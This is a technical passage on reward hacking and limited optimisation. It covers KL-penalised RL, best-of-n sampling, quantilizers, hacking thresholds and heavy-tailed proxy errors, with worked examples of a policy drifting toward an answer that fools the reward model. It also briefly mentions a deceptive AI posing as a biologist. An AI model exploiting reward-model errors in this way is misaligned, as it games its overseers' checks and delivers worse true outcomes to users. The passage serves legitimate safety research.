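Suppose the reference policy gives an ordinary answer with probability 0.9, a good answer with probability 0.099, and an exploit (an answer that fools the reward model) with probability 0.001. The proxy rewards are 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 respectively, and the true rewards are 0.5, 0.7 and −1. Over the reference policy's answers, the proxy is exactly right 99.9% of the time and its average error is only 0.002.

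| $\beta$ | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Proxy reward | True reward | KL (nats) | Exploit's ratio | Cap on ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.520 | 0.518 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 0.2 | 76.2% | 22.8% | 1.0% | 0.551 | 0.530 | 0.09 | 10 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 50.6% | 41.1% | 8.3% | 0.624 | 0.457 | 0.66 | 83 | 148 |
| 0.05 | 3.2% | 19.1% | 77.7% | 0.927 | −0.628 | 5.19 | 777 | 22,026 |

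The proxy reward rises all the way down the table. The true reward peaks almost exactly at $\beta = 0.2$, with a gain of about 0.012. That gain is gone by $\beta \approx 0.13$, only 0.27 nats from the reference policy. The good answer stays more likely than the exploit at first because it starts out 99 times as likely. But the exploit scores 0.3 higher on the proxy, and this advantage matters more as $\beta$ shrinks. The two are equally likely at $\beta \approx 0.065$, and below that the exploit takes probability from the good answers too.

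The upper limit on the exploit's probability depends on its score as well as on $\beta$. If the reward model scored the exploit 3 instead of 1, then at $\beta = 0.2$ it would make up 99.6% of answers instead of 1.0%, and the KL divergence would be 6.85 nats instead of 0.09. The reference policy and $\beta$ are the same in both cases, so fixing $\beta$ doesn't determine how far the policy moves from the reference.

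### The Bayesian reading

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence from the reward, and the optimal policy is the posterior. For example, if $\beta = 1$ and $r(y)$ is the log probability that a text $y$ is inoffensive, the optimal policy is the reference model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

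Other values of $\beta$ correspond to different numbers of approvals. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the policy, so we can subtract 1 from the proxy rewards in the example to get −0.5, −0.3 and 0. Their exponentials, 0.61, 0.74 and 1, can serve as the probabilities that a judge approves of an ordinary answer, a good answer and the exploit. Because $e^{r/\beta}$ is $e^r$ raised to the power $1/\beta$, setting $\beta = 0.05$ is equivalent to learning that 20 independent judges all approved. The probability of 20 approvals is 0.0045% for an ordinary answer, 0.25% for a good one and 100% for the exploit. Updating on them raises the exploit's probability from 0.1% to 77.7%. This overstates the evidence, because there is only one judge and the formula counts its mistake about the exploit 20 times.

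*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly describes a strong KL penalty as giving a modest update and a weak one as much like taking the reward as almost absolute truth.

Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why the penalty is needed. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs, which in the example means giving the exploit every time. They argue that this collapse would be undesirable even with a perfect reward, because a language model should produce varied outputs. They also distinguish two ways training can go wrong, since the posterior may be the wrong target or training may fail to reach it. If the reward scores the exploit too highly, the posterior is the wrong target, and Bayes' rule doesn't correct that.

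### The cost of reaching the optimum

In principle, anyone can sample from the optimal policy without training by repeatedly drawing answers from the reference policy and keeping each answer $y$ with probability $e^{(r(y)-r_{\max})/\beta}$. The kept answers follow $\pi^*$ exactly. If $r_{\max}$ is the score of an answer that the reference policy can give, the average number of draws per kept answer is $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}/Z$, which is also the optimal policy's maximum ratio, the one that limits the harm. In the example, that means about 10 draws at $\beta = 0.2$, 83 at 0.1 and 777 at 0.05.

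Learning such a policy can take just as many samples. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) study algorithms that can use a model only by sampling from it. For rewards between 0 and $R$, they prove that in the worst case any such algorithm needs at least on the order of $e^{R/\beta}$ samples or the maximum ratio, whichever is smaller. An optimizer that has to find a very rare exploit by chance therefore needs many samples.

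That difficulty may not protect anyone for long, though. Under further assumptions, Foster and colleagues show that exploring token by token replaces the ratio for the whole answer with the ratio for a single token. If training doubles the probability of each of 100 tokens, the whole answer becomes about $10^{30}$ times as likely, but the ratio at each token is only 2.

In practice, developers adjust a network's weights by gradient steps, and Korbak and colleagues note that the optimum $\pi^*$ may be a distribution that no setting of the weights can represent. The derivation shows that a policy's objective falls short of the maximum by exactly $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. A nearly optimal policy is therefore close to $\pi^*$ in KL divergence, but that closeness gives little protection against rare disasters.

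If the reference policy in the $\beta = 0.2$ example also causes a disaster once in a million answers, and the disaster's proxy reward lies within the existing range, the optimal policy causes it at most 12 times in a million. If training stops 0.001 short of the best objective, after capturing more than nine-tenths of the available gain, the trained policy is 0.005 nats from the optimum. A policy that close to the optimum could still cause the disaster as often as 1,300 times in a million, because the cap on the maximum ratio does not carry over to nearly optimal policies.

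Real training can miss the optimum by much more. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained models on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In one test they used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, which caps the ratio at $e^{1000}$, or about $10^{434}$, too high to limit anything. The optimal policy would almost always answer correctly on any problem that the starting model had a realistic chance of solving. Without the penalty, accuracy on the training problems rose only from 26.1% to 42.5%, and models trained with and without the penalty had similar accuracy on a single attempt.

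### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the reference?

Yue and colleagues contributed to a wider dispute. Many researchers think reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to do what it could already do, while others think it can teach new behaviour. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

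The reweighting formula makes a clear prediction here. With a reward of 0 or 1, every correct answer to a problem gains by the same factor. If the reference policy is right with probability $c$, the optimal policy is right with probability

$$\frac{e^{1/\beta}\,c}{1 - c + e^{1/\beta}\,c}$$

which is never below $c$. From this, Wu and colleagues prove that exact reweighting cannot lower expected pass@k for any $k$.

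This rule often fails for trained models. Yue and colleagues compared trained models with their base models, the versions before this training, on mathematics, code and visual problems. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at $k = 128$. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the base model's reasoning on very hard problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained correct reasoning.

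Wu and colleagues compared models question by question, with up to thousands of attempts at each. ProRL-1.5B-v2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with unusually long training, solved 48 questions that its base model never solved and failed on 175 that the base model did solve. Both solved another 2,388. Some of these changes are luck, since a question solved once in thousands of attempts could easily go unsolved in a second run. But if training reweighted answers exactly, there should be more gains than losses, and every model they tested had more losses.

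These results support the view that training amplifies existing behaviour, but also show that it does so unevenly. Some correct answers become more likely and others less likely, even though they earn the same reward. One reason is that the model learns only from the answers sampled during training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that if none of the sampled answers to a problem is correct, there is no correct answer to reinforce.

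Amplifying what a model already does is different from making it more confident. To test confidence alone, researchers *sharpen* the model's distribution by raising its probabilities to a power and renormalizing. This is also a reweighting, with the model's own log-probability as the reward. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) compared sharpening with training on correctness, using models of three and four billion parameters. Sharpening was sometimes competitive on easier mathematics but unreliable, and training on correctness did consistently better on hard competition problems. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B to maximize its own likelihood, its MATH-500 score reached 63.5% and then fell to 19.6%, because the likeliest texts tended to be short. The model's likelihood stopped being a good proxy for correctness when training pushed it far enough.

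*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traced most of the gain from reinforcement learning to a small share of tokens. Training had raised a four-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, from 10.0% to 19.3%. Sharpening the base model brought no gain there. The team then let the base model write, but used the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35% by itself. The base model could evidently write most of a correct solution but seldom made the few choices that led to one.

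The case that reinforcement learning can produce new behaviour rests partly on experiments with rewards more detailed than right or wrong. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning can succeed on programming tasks where the base model failed every sampled attempt, though a right-or-wrong reward fails there because no attempt earns it. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a small model produced a target string about 0.5% of the time. Training with a right-or-wrong reward failed, but a reward for partial matches raised the rate to nearly 50%. This is evidence that reinforcement learning can make rare behaviour common, but it is still consistent with reweighting, since the string became only about 100 times as likely.

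*KARL* (2026) describes a trained search agent that did better with two attempts per task than its base model did with sixteen. That is a large practical improvement, but sixteen attempts are too few to show that the base model lacked a behaviour. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing sixteen times in a row.

Other studies suggest that the effect of reinforcement learning on pass@$k$ at large $k$ depends on earlier training. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found, on controlled tasks, that reinforcement learning improved pass@128 only where pre-training had covered the task thinly and the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it started directly from a pre-training checkpoint.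 When the model had first learned from worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but had little or even negative effect at larger $k$.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) disputes the use of pass@k as a measure, arguing that it gives base models credit for correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. When the researchers also required the reasoning to be correct, training helped at every $k$. Guessing is less likely to explain the results on code, where a program has to pass a set of tests. Yue and colleagues also left open whether much larger training runs would overtake the base models.

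On balance, the evidence favours amplification on tasks that pre-training covered well, with exceptions where rewards are richer or coverage is thin. But even if training only amplified what the base model already does, that would do little to support the argument from distance. In the three-output example, amplification alone raises the exploit from 0.1% to 77.7% of answers. A search through 8,192 samples from the base model would miss a one-in-a-million disastrous output 99% of the time, and if training then made that output common, people would reasonably regard it as new.

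## Limits set by sampling: best-of-n and quantilizers

Developers can also optimize without changing a model's weights, by choosing among its outputs. The selection method caps the maximum ratio. Unlike the cap from a KL penalty, this cap does not depend on the range of the proxy's scores or on whether training reaches the optimum.

### Best-of-n

In *best-of-n* sampling, the system draws $n$ answers to a prompt independently from the reference policy, scores each with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. It can return an answer only if it has drawn that answer at least once. The chance of that is at most $n$ times the chance of getting the answer in a single draw, so

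$$\pi_n(y) \le n\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

The same argument works for any group of answers. If the reference policy gives a disastrous answer with probability $p$, best-of-n gives one with probability at most $1-(1-p)^n$, which is at most $np$. This bound holds even if the reward model scores every disastrous answer above every other answer.

To find the KL divergence, replace each answer's score with its percentile $u$ among the reference policy's answers, so that a single draw is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of $n$ draws then has density $n u^{n-1}$, and the average of $\ln u$ under that density is $-1/n$. The divergence is therefore

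$$\mathbb{E}\,[\ln n + (n-1)\ln u] = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Researchers had long treated this formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that it is only an upper bound. A likely answer covers a range of percentiles, and merging them into one outcome never increases the divergence. In the paper's example of a model with two equally likely outputs, the formula gives 1.40 nats at $n = 10$ and grows without limit as $n$ increases, but the true divergence is 0.69 nats and can never exceed $\ln 2$. The formula is accurate when every answer is very unlikely, as most long answers are. If no answer has a probability above one in a billion, the error at $n = 1{,}000$ is at most 0.002 nats.

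At $n = 1{,}000$ the bound is 5.91 nats. By the earlier two-outcome calculation, an arbitrary policy at that distance could cause a one-in-a-million disaster in about 48% of its answers, while best-of-1,000 causes it in at most 0.1%. The arbitrary policy reaches 48% by making disasters about 478,000 times as likely and everything else about half as likely. Best-of-1,000 can't do this, because only about one in a thousand sets of 1,000 draws contains a disaster. Its divergence comes from favouring the whole top of the ranking. About 63% of its answers come from the top 0.1% of the reference policy's answers, and nearly all come from the top 1%.

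Most of the improvement comes from the first few draws. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-n beats a single answer from the reference policy at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, as judged by the same reward model. Without ties, the win rate is exactly $n/(n+1)$, because the single answer wins only if it is the highest of $n+1$ equally placed draws. The win rate is then 91% at $n = 10$ and 99.9% at $n = 1{,}000$, so the last 990 draws add nine percentage points while the cap on the probability of disaster rises a hundredfold.

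A moderate $n$ can therefore be a good compromise. If 10% of the reference policy's answers are good and the reward model ranks them highest, 22 draws will include a good one 90% of the time, and the probability of a disaster stays below 22 in a million. But if a disaster cancels the value of 100,000 good answers, as before, the average loss from disasters could still equal the value of 2.2 good answers per reply at $n = 22$, and 100 at $n = 1{,}000$. Neither is acceptable, so developers would need to start with a safer reference policy.

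The cap also applies only when the system selects once among whole answers. In a blockwise version, which Beirami and colleagues also analyse, the system writes an answer in pieces and picks the best of $n$ candidates for each piece. The ratios multiply, so choosing among four candidates for each of ten pieces can make an answer about a million times as likely. Other developers, including Meta with Llama 2, have fine-tuned models on best-of-n outputs. Such a model only approximates the best-of-n distribution, and nothing guarantees that it stays within the cap for rare answers.

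### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's 2016 workshop paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, proposed a way to get the most proxy reward under a given cap. A *quantilizer* ranks the reference policy's actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, keeping their relative probabilities. An action entirely inside the top fraction gets probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)/q$, one below it gets zero, and one on the boundary gets the remaining probability. With $q = 1$, the quantilizer copies the reference policy. As $q$ approaches zero, it picks the highest-scoring action that the reference policy could take.

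No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely, so the earlier bound for a maximum ratio applies with $M = 1/q$. For any cost $c$ that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\,c \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\,c$$

*New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, states that choosing from the top 10% does at most 10 times as much harm on average as the reference policy, and choosing from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much.

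The quantilizer is optimal if designers know only that the cost is never negative and that its average under the reference policy is at most $k$. Suppose another policy multiplies some action's probability by $M$ and no action's by more. If all the cost comes from that action, the policy's expected cost can reach $Mk$. So a policy can guarantee a cost of at most $k/q$ only if it multiplies no action's probability by more than $1/q$. The quantilizer gets the highest average proxy reward within that limit because it raises the best-scoring action's probability to its cap, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1.

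Best-of-n with $n = 1/q$ has the same cap as a quantilizer but selects less strongly for proxy reward. With ten draws, its answer is on average at the 91st percentile of proxy reward, while a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ averages the 95th. The table shows both methods on the three-output example from the previous section, in which the exploit has the highest proxy reward and a true reward of −1.

| Method | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | True reward | KL (nats) |
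|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.518 | 0 |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.2$ | 76.2% | 22.8% | 1.0% | 0.530 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-10 | 34.9% | 64.1% | 1.0% | 0.613 | 0.89 |
| Quantilizer, $q = 0.1$ | 0% | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.683 | 2.30 |

All three methods make the exploit about ten times as likely. The quantilizer is furthest from the reference policy in KL divergence but has the highest true reward, so KL divergence is a poor guide to safety here. The sampling methods use only the ranking of the scores, so raising the exploit's score from 1 to 3 would not change them, but it would make the exploit dominate the KL-penalized policy.

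MIRI also answers an old objection that an agent aiming for "good enough" might build a maximizer to do its work. A quantilizer could do this too, but at most $1/q$ times as often as the reference policy does. If people would hand a task to an unrestrained optimizer once in a million times, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ would do it at most once in 10,000.

### When the guarantee fails or is too weak

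The guarantee requires that whatever the proxy leaves out can only lower the true reward. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) drops this assumption. Carey writes the true reward as the proxy plus a hidden part, and assumes that the hidden part averages at least $-k$ over human demonstrations. The best strategy then depends on how extreme the hidden part can be.

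If the hidden part is never above some $c$ but can be arbitrarily bad, the quantilizer gives the best guarantee. Its average hidden reward is at least

$$-\frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,c$$

The second term accounts for the possibility that hidden benefits in the demonstrations were offsetting hidden harms. At $q = 0.1$, the quantilizer might multiply the harms by ten and drop the benefits, so with $c = 1$ the term subtracts another 9 units. MIRI acknowledges this weakness for cases in which ordinary actions tend to turn out very well or very badly.

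If the hidden part can be arbitrarily good but never worse than $-c$, either full optimization or pure imitation gives the best guarantee, depending on whether the extra proxy reward is worth the possible loss of $c$. Intermediate values of $q$ have no advantage. If the hidden part has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has any guarantee. For example, suppose the demonstrator takes two actions 10% of the time each, and their hidden rewards, $-m$ and $+m$, cancel out. A policy that takes the first action twice as often and never takes the second loses $0.2m$ on average, and $m$ could be any size.

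For rare disasters, the quantilizer's assumption seems the most realistic of the three, because designers usually worry more about hidden catastrophes than about losing very large hidden benefits. But they still need a reliable estimate of how much harm the reference policy does on average, as with any cap on the maximum ratio.

Even when the assumption holds, a poor choice of $q$ can give a bad result. In the three-output example, $q = 0.9$ includes so many ordinary answers that true reward is only 0.520, barely above the reference policy's. At $q = 0.001$, only the exploit remains and true reward is −1. If the example had no good answers, only the exploit would get a high proxy reward, and no value of $q$ would help because the problem would be the proxy itself. An alternative design picks from all actions that score within a few percent of the maximum, which avoids mediocre answers but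 loses the $1/q$ cap.

MIRI notes that repeated decisions are a further problem. Suppose an agent makes 20 yes-or-no choices and the reference policy decides each by a fair coin. A quantilizer with $q = 0.5$, applied to each choice separately, can always pick the option it ranks higher. No single choice becomes more than twice as likely, but one sequence goes from a probability of about one in a million to certainty. If the harm depends on the sequence, the guarantee for single choices gives no useful protection. Designers can quantilize over whole plans, which keeps the $1/q$ cap for the complete sequence. But if success takes a top-10% choice at each of 20 steps, the reference policy produces a successful plan with a probability of only $10^{-20}$, and a $q$ small enough to find one gives almost no protection.

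### Quantilizers as optimizers with few bits

Some critics argue that a quantilizer is equivalent to an unrestricted optimizer that can output only about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. In a fixed list of random draws from the reference policy, roughly one entry in every $1/q$ belongs to the top fraction $q$. An optimizer that can only pick a position on the list therefore needs about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits to match the quantilizer, or about 10 bits at $q = 0.001$. Conversely, suppose the reference policy generates strategies from random bits. The best strategy that takes $b$ bits to specify then has a probability of about $2^{-b}$, so a quantilizer with $q$ at that level does at least as well as an optimizer limited to $b$ bits. People had already considered making an AI safe by restricting its output and found it unsatisfactory, so on this view quantilizers offer nothing new.

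The equivalence holds up to a constant number of bits, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the danger of ten bits depends on the reference policy. Suppose a robot that draws motor commands at random would stack a box once in $2^{500}$ attempts. A useful quantilizer would then need about 500 bits, enough to specify a short and possibly harmful program. If the reference policy instead imitates a human operator who succeeds half the time, one bit is enough to select the successful attempts. The safety comes mostly from the reference policy, and the quantilizer preserves a known fraction of it.

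The small number of bits also limits what a quantilizer can achieve. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn (2022) considers the natural way to build one, which is to sample many times from a language model trained on human text and keep a top answer. Ten bits of selection takes about 1,000 samples and 20 bits about a million, so Jermyn suspects developers would do better to train a larger model. Harder selection also favours stranger outputs. The model may go from imitating a capable biologist to imitating that biologist on an exceptional day, or a deceptive AI posing as a biologist.

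One reader replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that optimize without a trusted reference policy, not safer than the language model itself. The reader also suggested that developers could avoid repeated sampling by training a second model on the selected outputs, though a trained copy would lose the exact cap. The guarantee requires only a finite average cost under the reference policy, so it can hold even if the hidden cost has no upper bound, although another reader objected that it would not.

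### Experiments with quantilizers

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed proxies. In Mountain Car, the aim is to drive a car out of a valley as quickly as possible, and the proxy rewarded being further to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to stay upright and move forward, and the proxy rewarded leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game score, and the true reward was the score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, which earns points indefinitely. Human players supplied 901 recorded runs of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball.

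The quantilizers were networks trained to imitate the top-scoring runs, with $q$ from 0.5 down to 0.01. Carey compared them with a network that imitated all the runs and with reinforcement learning agents that maximized the proxy. In all three tasks, the reinforcement learning agents earned a high proxy reward but a low true reward, and the quantilizers earned a higher true reward. Only the Hopper quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ clearly beat the network that imitated all the runs. The other Hopper quantilizers did about as well as that network, and those for Mountain Car and Video Pinball did somewhat worse.

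Theory had predicted a different pattern, since the guarantee applied only to Video Pinball, the one task in which the hidden part of the reward had an upper limit. Small samples may explain part of this mismatch, because the top 1% of runs is about 38 runs in Hopper but only 4 in Video Pinball. The networks also only approximated the top fraction, while the guarantee covers an exact quantilizer. The experiments are good evidence that limited optimization of a bad proxy can beat unlimited optimization of it, but weak evidence that it beats not optimizing at all.

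### Hacking thresholds

Raising $n$ loosens the cap, so best-of-n can overoptimize just as reinforcement learning can. In the three-output example, true reward peaks at 0.644 with 24 draws. By 113 draws, it is no higher than under the reference policy, and beyond about 530 it is negative. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls the peak the *hacking threshold*. Beyond it, proxy reward and KL divergence keep rising while true reward falls.

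They present a theorem that true reward, as a function of $n$, changes direction at most once. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If there is only one turning point, developers can search for it efficiently.

Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too general. If the exploit in the example instead has a true reward of 0, and a one-in-a-million answer with a true reward of 1 outranks it on the proxy, true reward rises to about 0.67 near 33 draws, falls to about 0.01 at 5,000 and climbs to nearly 1 at ten million. For best-of-n, the theorem's conclusion holds if true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. Reward models may often meet this condition, but developers would have to check. A fall in true reward at one value of $n$ doesn't prove that it will keep falling,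 and a collapse can still follow a rise.

The paper's tuning method, HedgeTune, estimates the threshold from a sample of outputs that have both proxy and true scores. A rare exploit can easily be missing from such a sample. With 1,000 scored outputs, there is a 37% chance that none of them is the one-in-a-thousand exploit from the example, in which case the sample would give no basis for stopping at 24 draws.

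The same paper introduces *Best-of-Poisson*, which draws one plus a Poisson-distributed number of answers and returns the best. When the proxy rewards are percentiles, it closely approximates the optimal KL-penalized policy. At the same average proxy reward, the two policies' KL divergences from the reference differ by at most about 0.007 nats. By the argument used for best-of-n, Best-of-Poisson's maximum ratio is at most the average number of draws. Replacing raw scores with percentiles gives the optimal KL-penalized policy a similar cap. With $\beta = 0.05$, its maximum ratio is about 20 for percentiles, compared with a cap of 485 million for raw scores between 0 and 1.

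### Coverage and the dispute over best-of-n

How well any selection method can do depends on how often the reference policy produces the answers that developers want. *Coverage* measures this by comparing the reference policy with some better policy $\pi^*$ that the developers would like to match:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right] = 1 + \chi^2(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

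A small $C$ means good coverage. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the reference policy's answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that every selection method, however many samples it draws, has some problem on which its average true reward falls short of that of $\pi^*$ by at least $\tfrac14\,\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $C = 100$, this minimum shortfall is 0.025 on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

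Their upper bound on the shortfall of best-of-n has two terms. The first shrinks roughly as $C/n$, because more draws are more likely to include an answer as good as those of $\pi^*$. The second is $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, the possible loss from exploiting the reward model's errors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under best-of-n is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$, and a policy with maximum ratio $n$ has $1 + \chi^2 \le n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this term is 0.1 at 100 draws. At 10,000 draws it is 1, the whole range of the reward.

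Because $n$ controls both parts, even the best choice of $n$ is a compromise. Huang and colleagues prove that the worst-case shortfall of best-of-n with this choice scales as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the best possible method achieves $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms. However, well-tuned best-of-n is nearly optimal when the maximum ratio of $\pi^*$ to the reference policy is small.

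They propose *InferenceTimePessimism*, which separates the amount of sampling from the strength of optimization. It aims for the policy that maximizes proxy reward minus a chi-squared penalty:

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The system estimates $\lambda$ from one batch of samples, then draws another and accepts each answer with a probability proportional to the factor on the right. That factor grows linearly with the score, not exponentially as under a KL penalty, so the maximum ratio is about the reward's range divided by $\beta$. The method is pessimistic in that it discounts high scores on answers the reference policy seldom gives. For a fixed $\beta$, extra samples make the approximation more accurate without weakening the guarantee.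 In a test on school mathematics problems, accuracy eventually fell under best-of-n as the number of samples grew, but not under the new method.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable verdict on best-of-n than Huang and colleagues, whose paper Block also co-wrote. They instead measure success by *win rate*, the probability that an answer is truly better than one from the reference policy, with ties counting as half. They measure the reward model's error by how often it disagrees with the true reward about which of two reference answers is better. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while the chi-squared method can be arbitrarily worse than the best alternative. Sriraman and Block add that in Huang and colleagues' own experiments, well-tuned best-of-n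 mostly matched or beat the chi-squared method on either quality or computation.

The theorems are consistent. Huang and colleagues' proof that best-of-n is suboptimal relies on rare answers with very large errors. These answers can greatly lower average reward, but each counts as only one loss in the win rate. If rewards are binary (right or wrong), average reward and win rate are equivalent, and the two papers agree that tuned best-of-n is optimal.

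Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is the more natural goal because developers train and evaluate reward models on comparisons, and a numerical true reward may not exist. That is reasonable for judging the style of a chat reply, but much less so for disasters. A disaster in one answer out of a thousand lowers the win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, but in the running example it lowers the average reward per reply by the value of 100 good answers. Sriraman and Block also prove that a small error on comparisons puts no useful limit on the loss of average reward. Huang and colleagues' measure accounts for the size of an error, though an estimate of $\varepsilon$ from ordinary samples can miss rare errors.

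Both papers find that best-of-n exploits the reward model when $n$ is too large, and fix this by separating the cap on how much more likely an answer can become from the number of samples. Sriraman and Block's version draws $N$ answers and returns a random one from the top $N/M$. As $N$ grows, this becomes Taylor's quantilizer with $q = 1/M$. Picking at random from the best 100 of 1,000 answers makes no answer more than 10 times as likely, and the same limit holds for picking from the best 100,000 of a million. A disaster that had a one-in-a-million chance therefore has at most a 10-in-a-million chance, however many answers the system draws.

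## Proxy errors that are rare but extreme

In the examples so far, every disaster did the same amount of harm, equal to the value of 100,000 good answers. The fifth premise requires some limit on how bad an outcome can be. Without one, a policy could make very bad outcomes only slightly more likely and still do unlimited harm on average. Whether this can happen within a small KL budget depends on how quickly outcomes become rarer as they get worse.

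### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a quantity is the probability that it exceeds some high value. Height has a light tail, and wealth has a heavy one. Two strangers with a combined height of 4.2 metres are probably both tall, but if two strangers have a combined wealth of a billion dollars, one of them probably owns nearly all of it.

A random variable $X$ is *heavy-tailed* if $e^{sx}\Pr(X > x)$ grows without limit as $x$ increases, for every positive $s$, which means that the tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. A normally distributed quantity exceeds its mean by more than 10 standard deviations less than once in $10^{23}$ draws. An exponentially distributed quantity with mean 1 exceeds 10 about once in 22,000 draws and 100 about once in $10^{43}$. A quantity that follows a power law with tail $t^{-2}$, starting at 1, has a mean of only 2, but it exceeds 10 once in 100 draws,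 100 once in 10,000 and a million once in a trillion.

A language model with a length limit can write only finitely many texts, so its rewards are never strictly heavy-tailed. The theory still applies approximately if the rewards follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values.

### High average reward at almost no distance

*Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, proves that limiting KL divergence does not limit the average of a heavy-tailed reward. For any target average and any KL budget above zero, some policy within the budget has an average reward above the target.

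The proof constructs the policy. Choose a high threshold $t$, raise the probability of rewards above $t$ to $c/t$, and scale down everything else to make room. Rewards above $t$ now add at least $c$ to the average. The cost in KL divergence is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{\Pr(X>t)}$$

If $X$ has a heavy tail, $\ln(1/\Pr(X>t))$ grows more slowly than $t$, at least along some sequence of thresholds, so the divergence from the checked distribution can be made as small as desired while the gain stays at least $c$.

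Take the power law above with a threshold of a million. The reference policy exceeds the threshold once in a trillion answers, and the new policy does so 10 times in a million. This adds at least 10 to the average reward, and in fact about 20, because rewards above a million average two million under this power law. The KL divergence is

$$10^{-5}\ln\frac{10^{-5}}{10^{-12}} + (1-10^{-5})\ln\frac{1-10^{-5}}{1-10^{-12}} \approx 0.00016 - 0.00001 = 0.00015 \text{ nats.}$$

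Shifting probability further into the tail of the reward distribution gives more reward for less divergence. Making rewards above one billion occur one time in a million adds at least 1,000 to the average reward and produces a divergence of only about 0.00003 nats.

The same construction fails for light tails. With an exponential tail of mean 1, raising the average by 10 this way requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats at any high threshold, and every policy with that average requires at least 7.6 nats. In general, a KL budget limits the average of a light-tailed reward, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the budget does. The sub-Gaussian bound given earlier is a special case.

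Kwa and colleagues also show that the result extends from distributions of rewards to language models. If the new policy multiplies the old policy's probability of each text by a factor that depends only on the text's reward, the divergence between their distributions of texts equals the divergence between their distributions of rewards. Such a policy exists because a model that writes one token at a time can produce any distribution over texts.

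### Wasted effort and disaster

In the paper, "catastrophic Goodhart" means that optimizing the proxy leaves the model about as good as it was before, which is a milder outcome than the name suggests. The proxy reward is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. If $X$ is heavy-tailed and $V$ is light-tailed, some policies with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy have an enormous average proxy reward. Their average true reward must still be close to the reference policy's, because $V$ is light-tailed.

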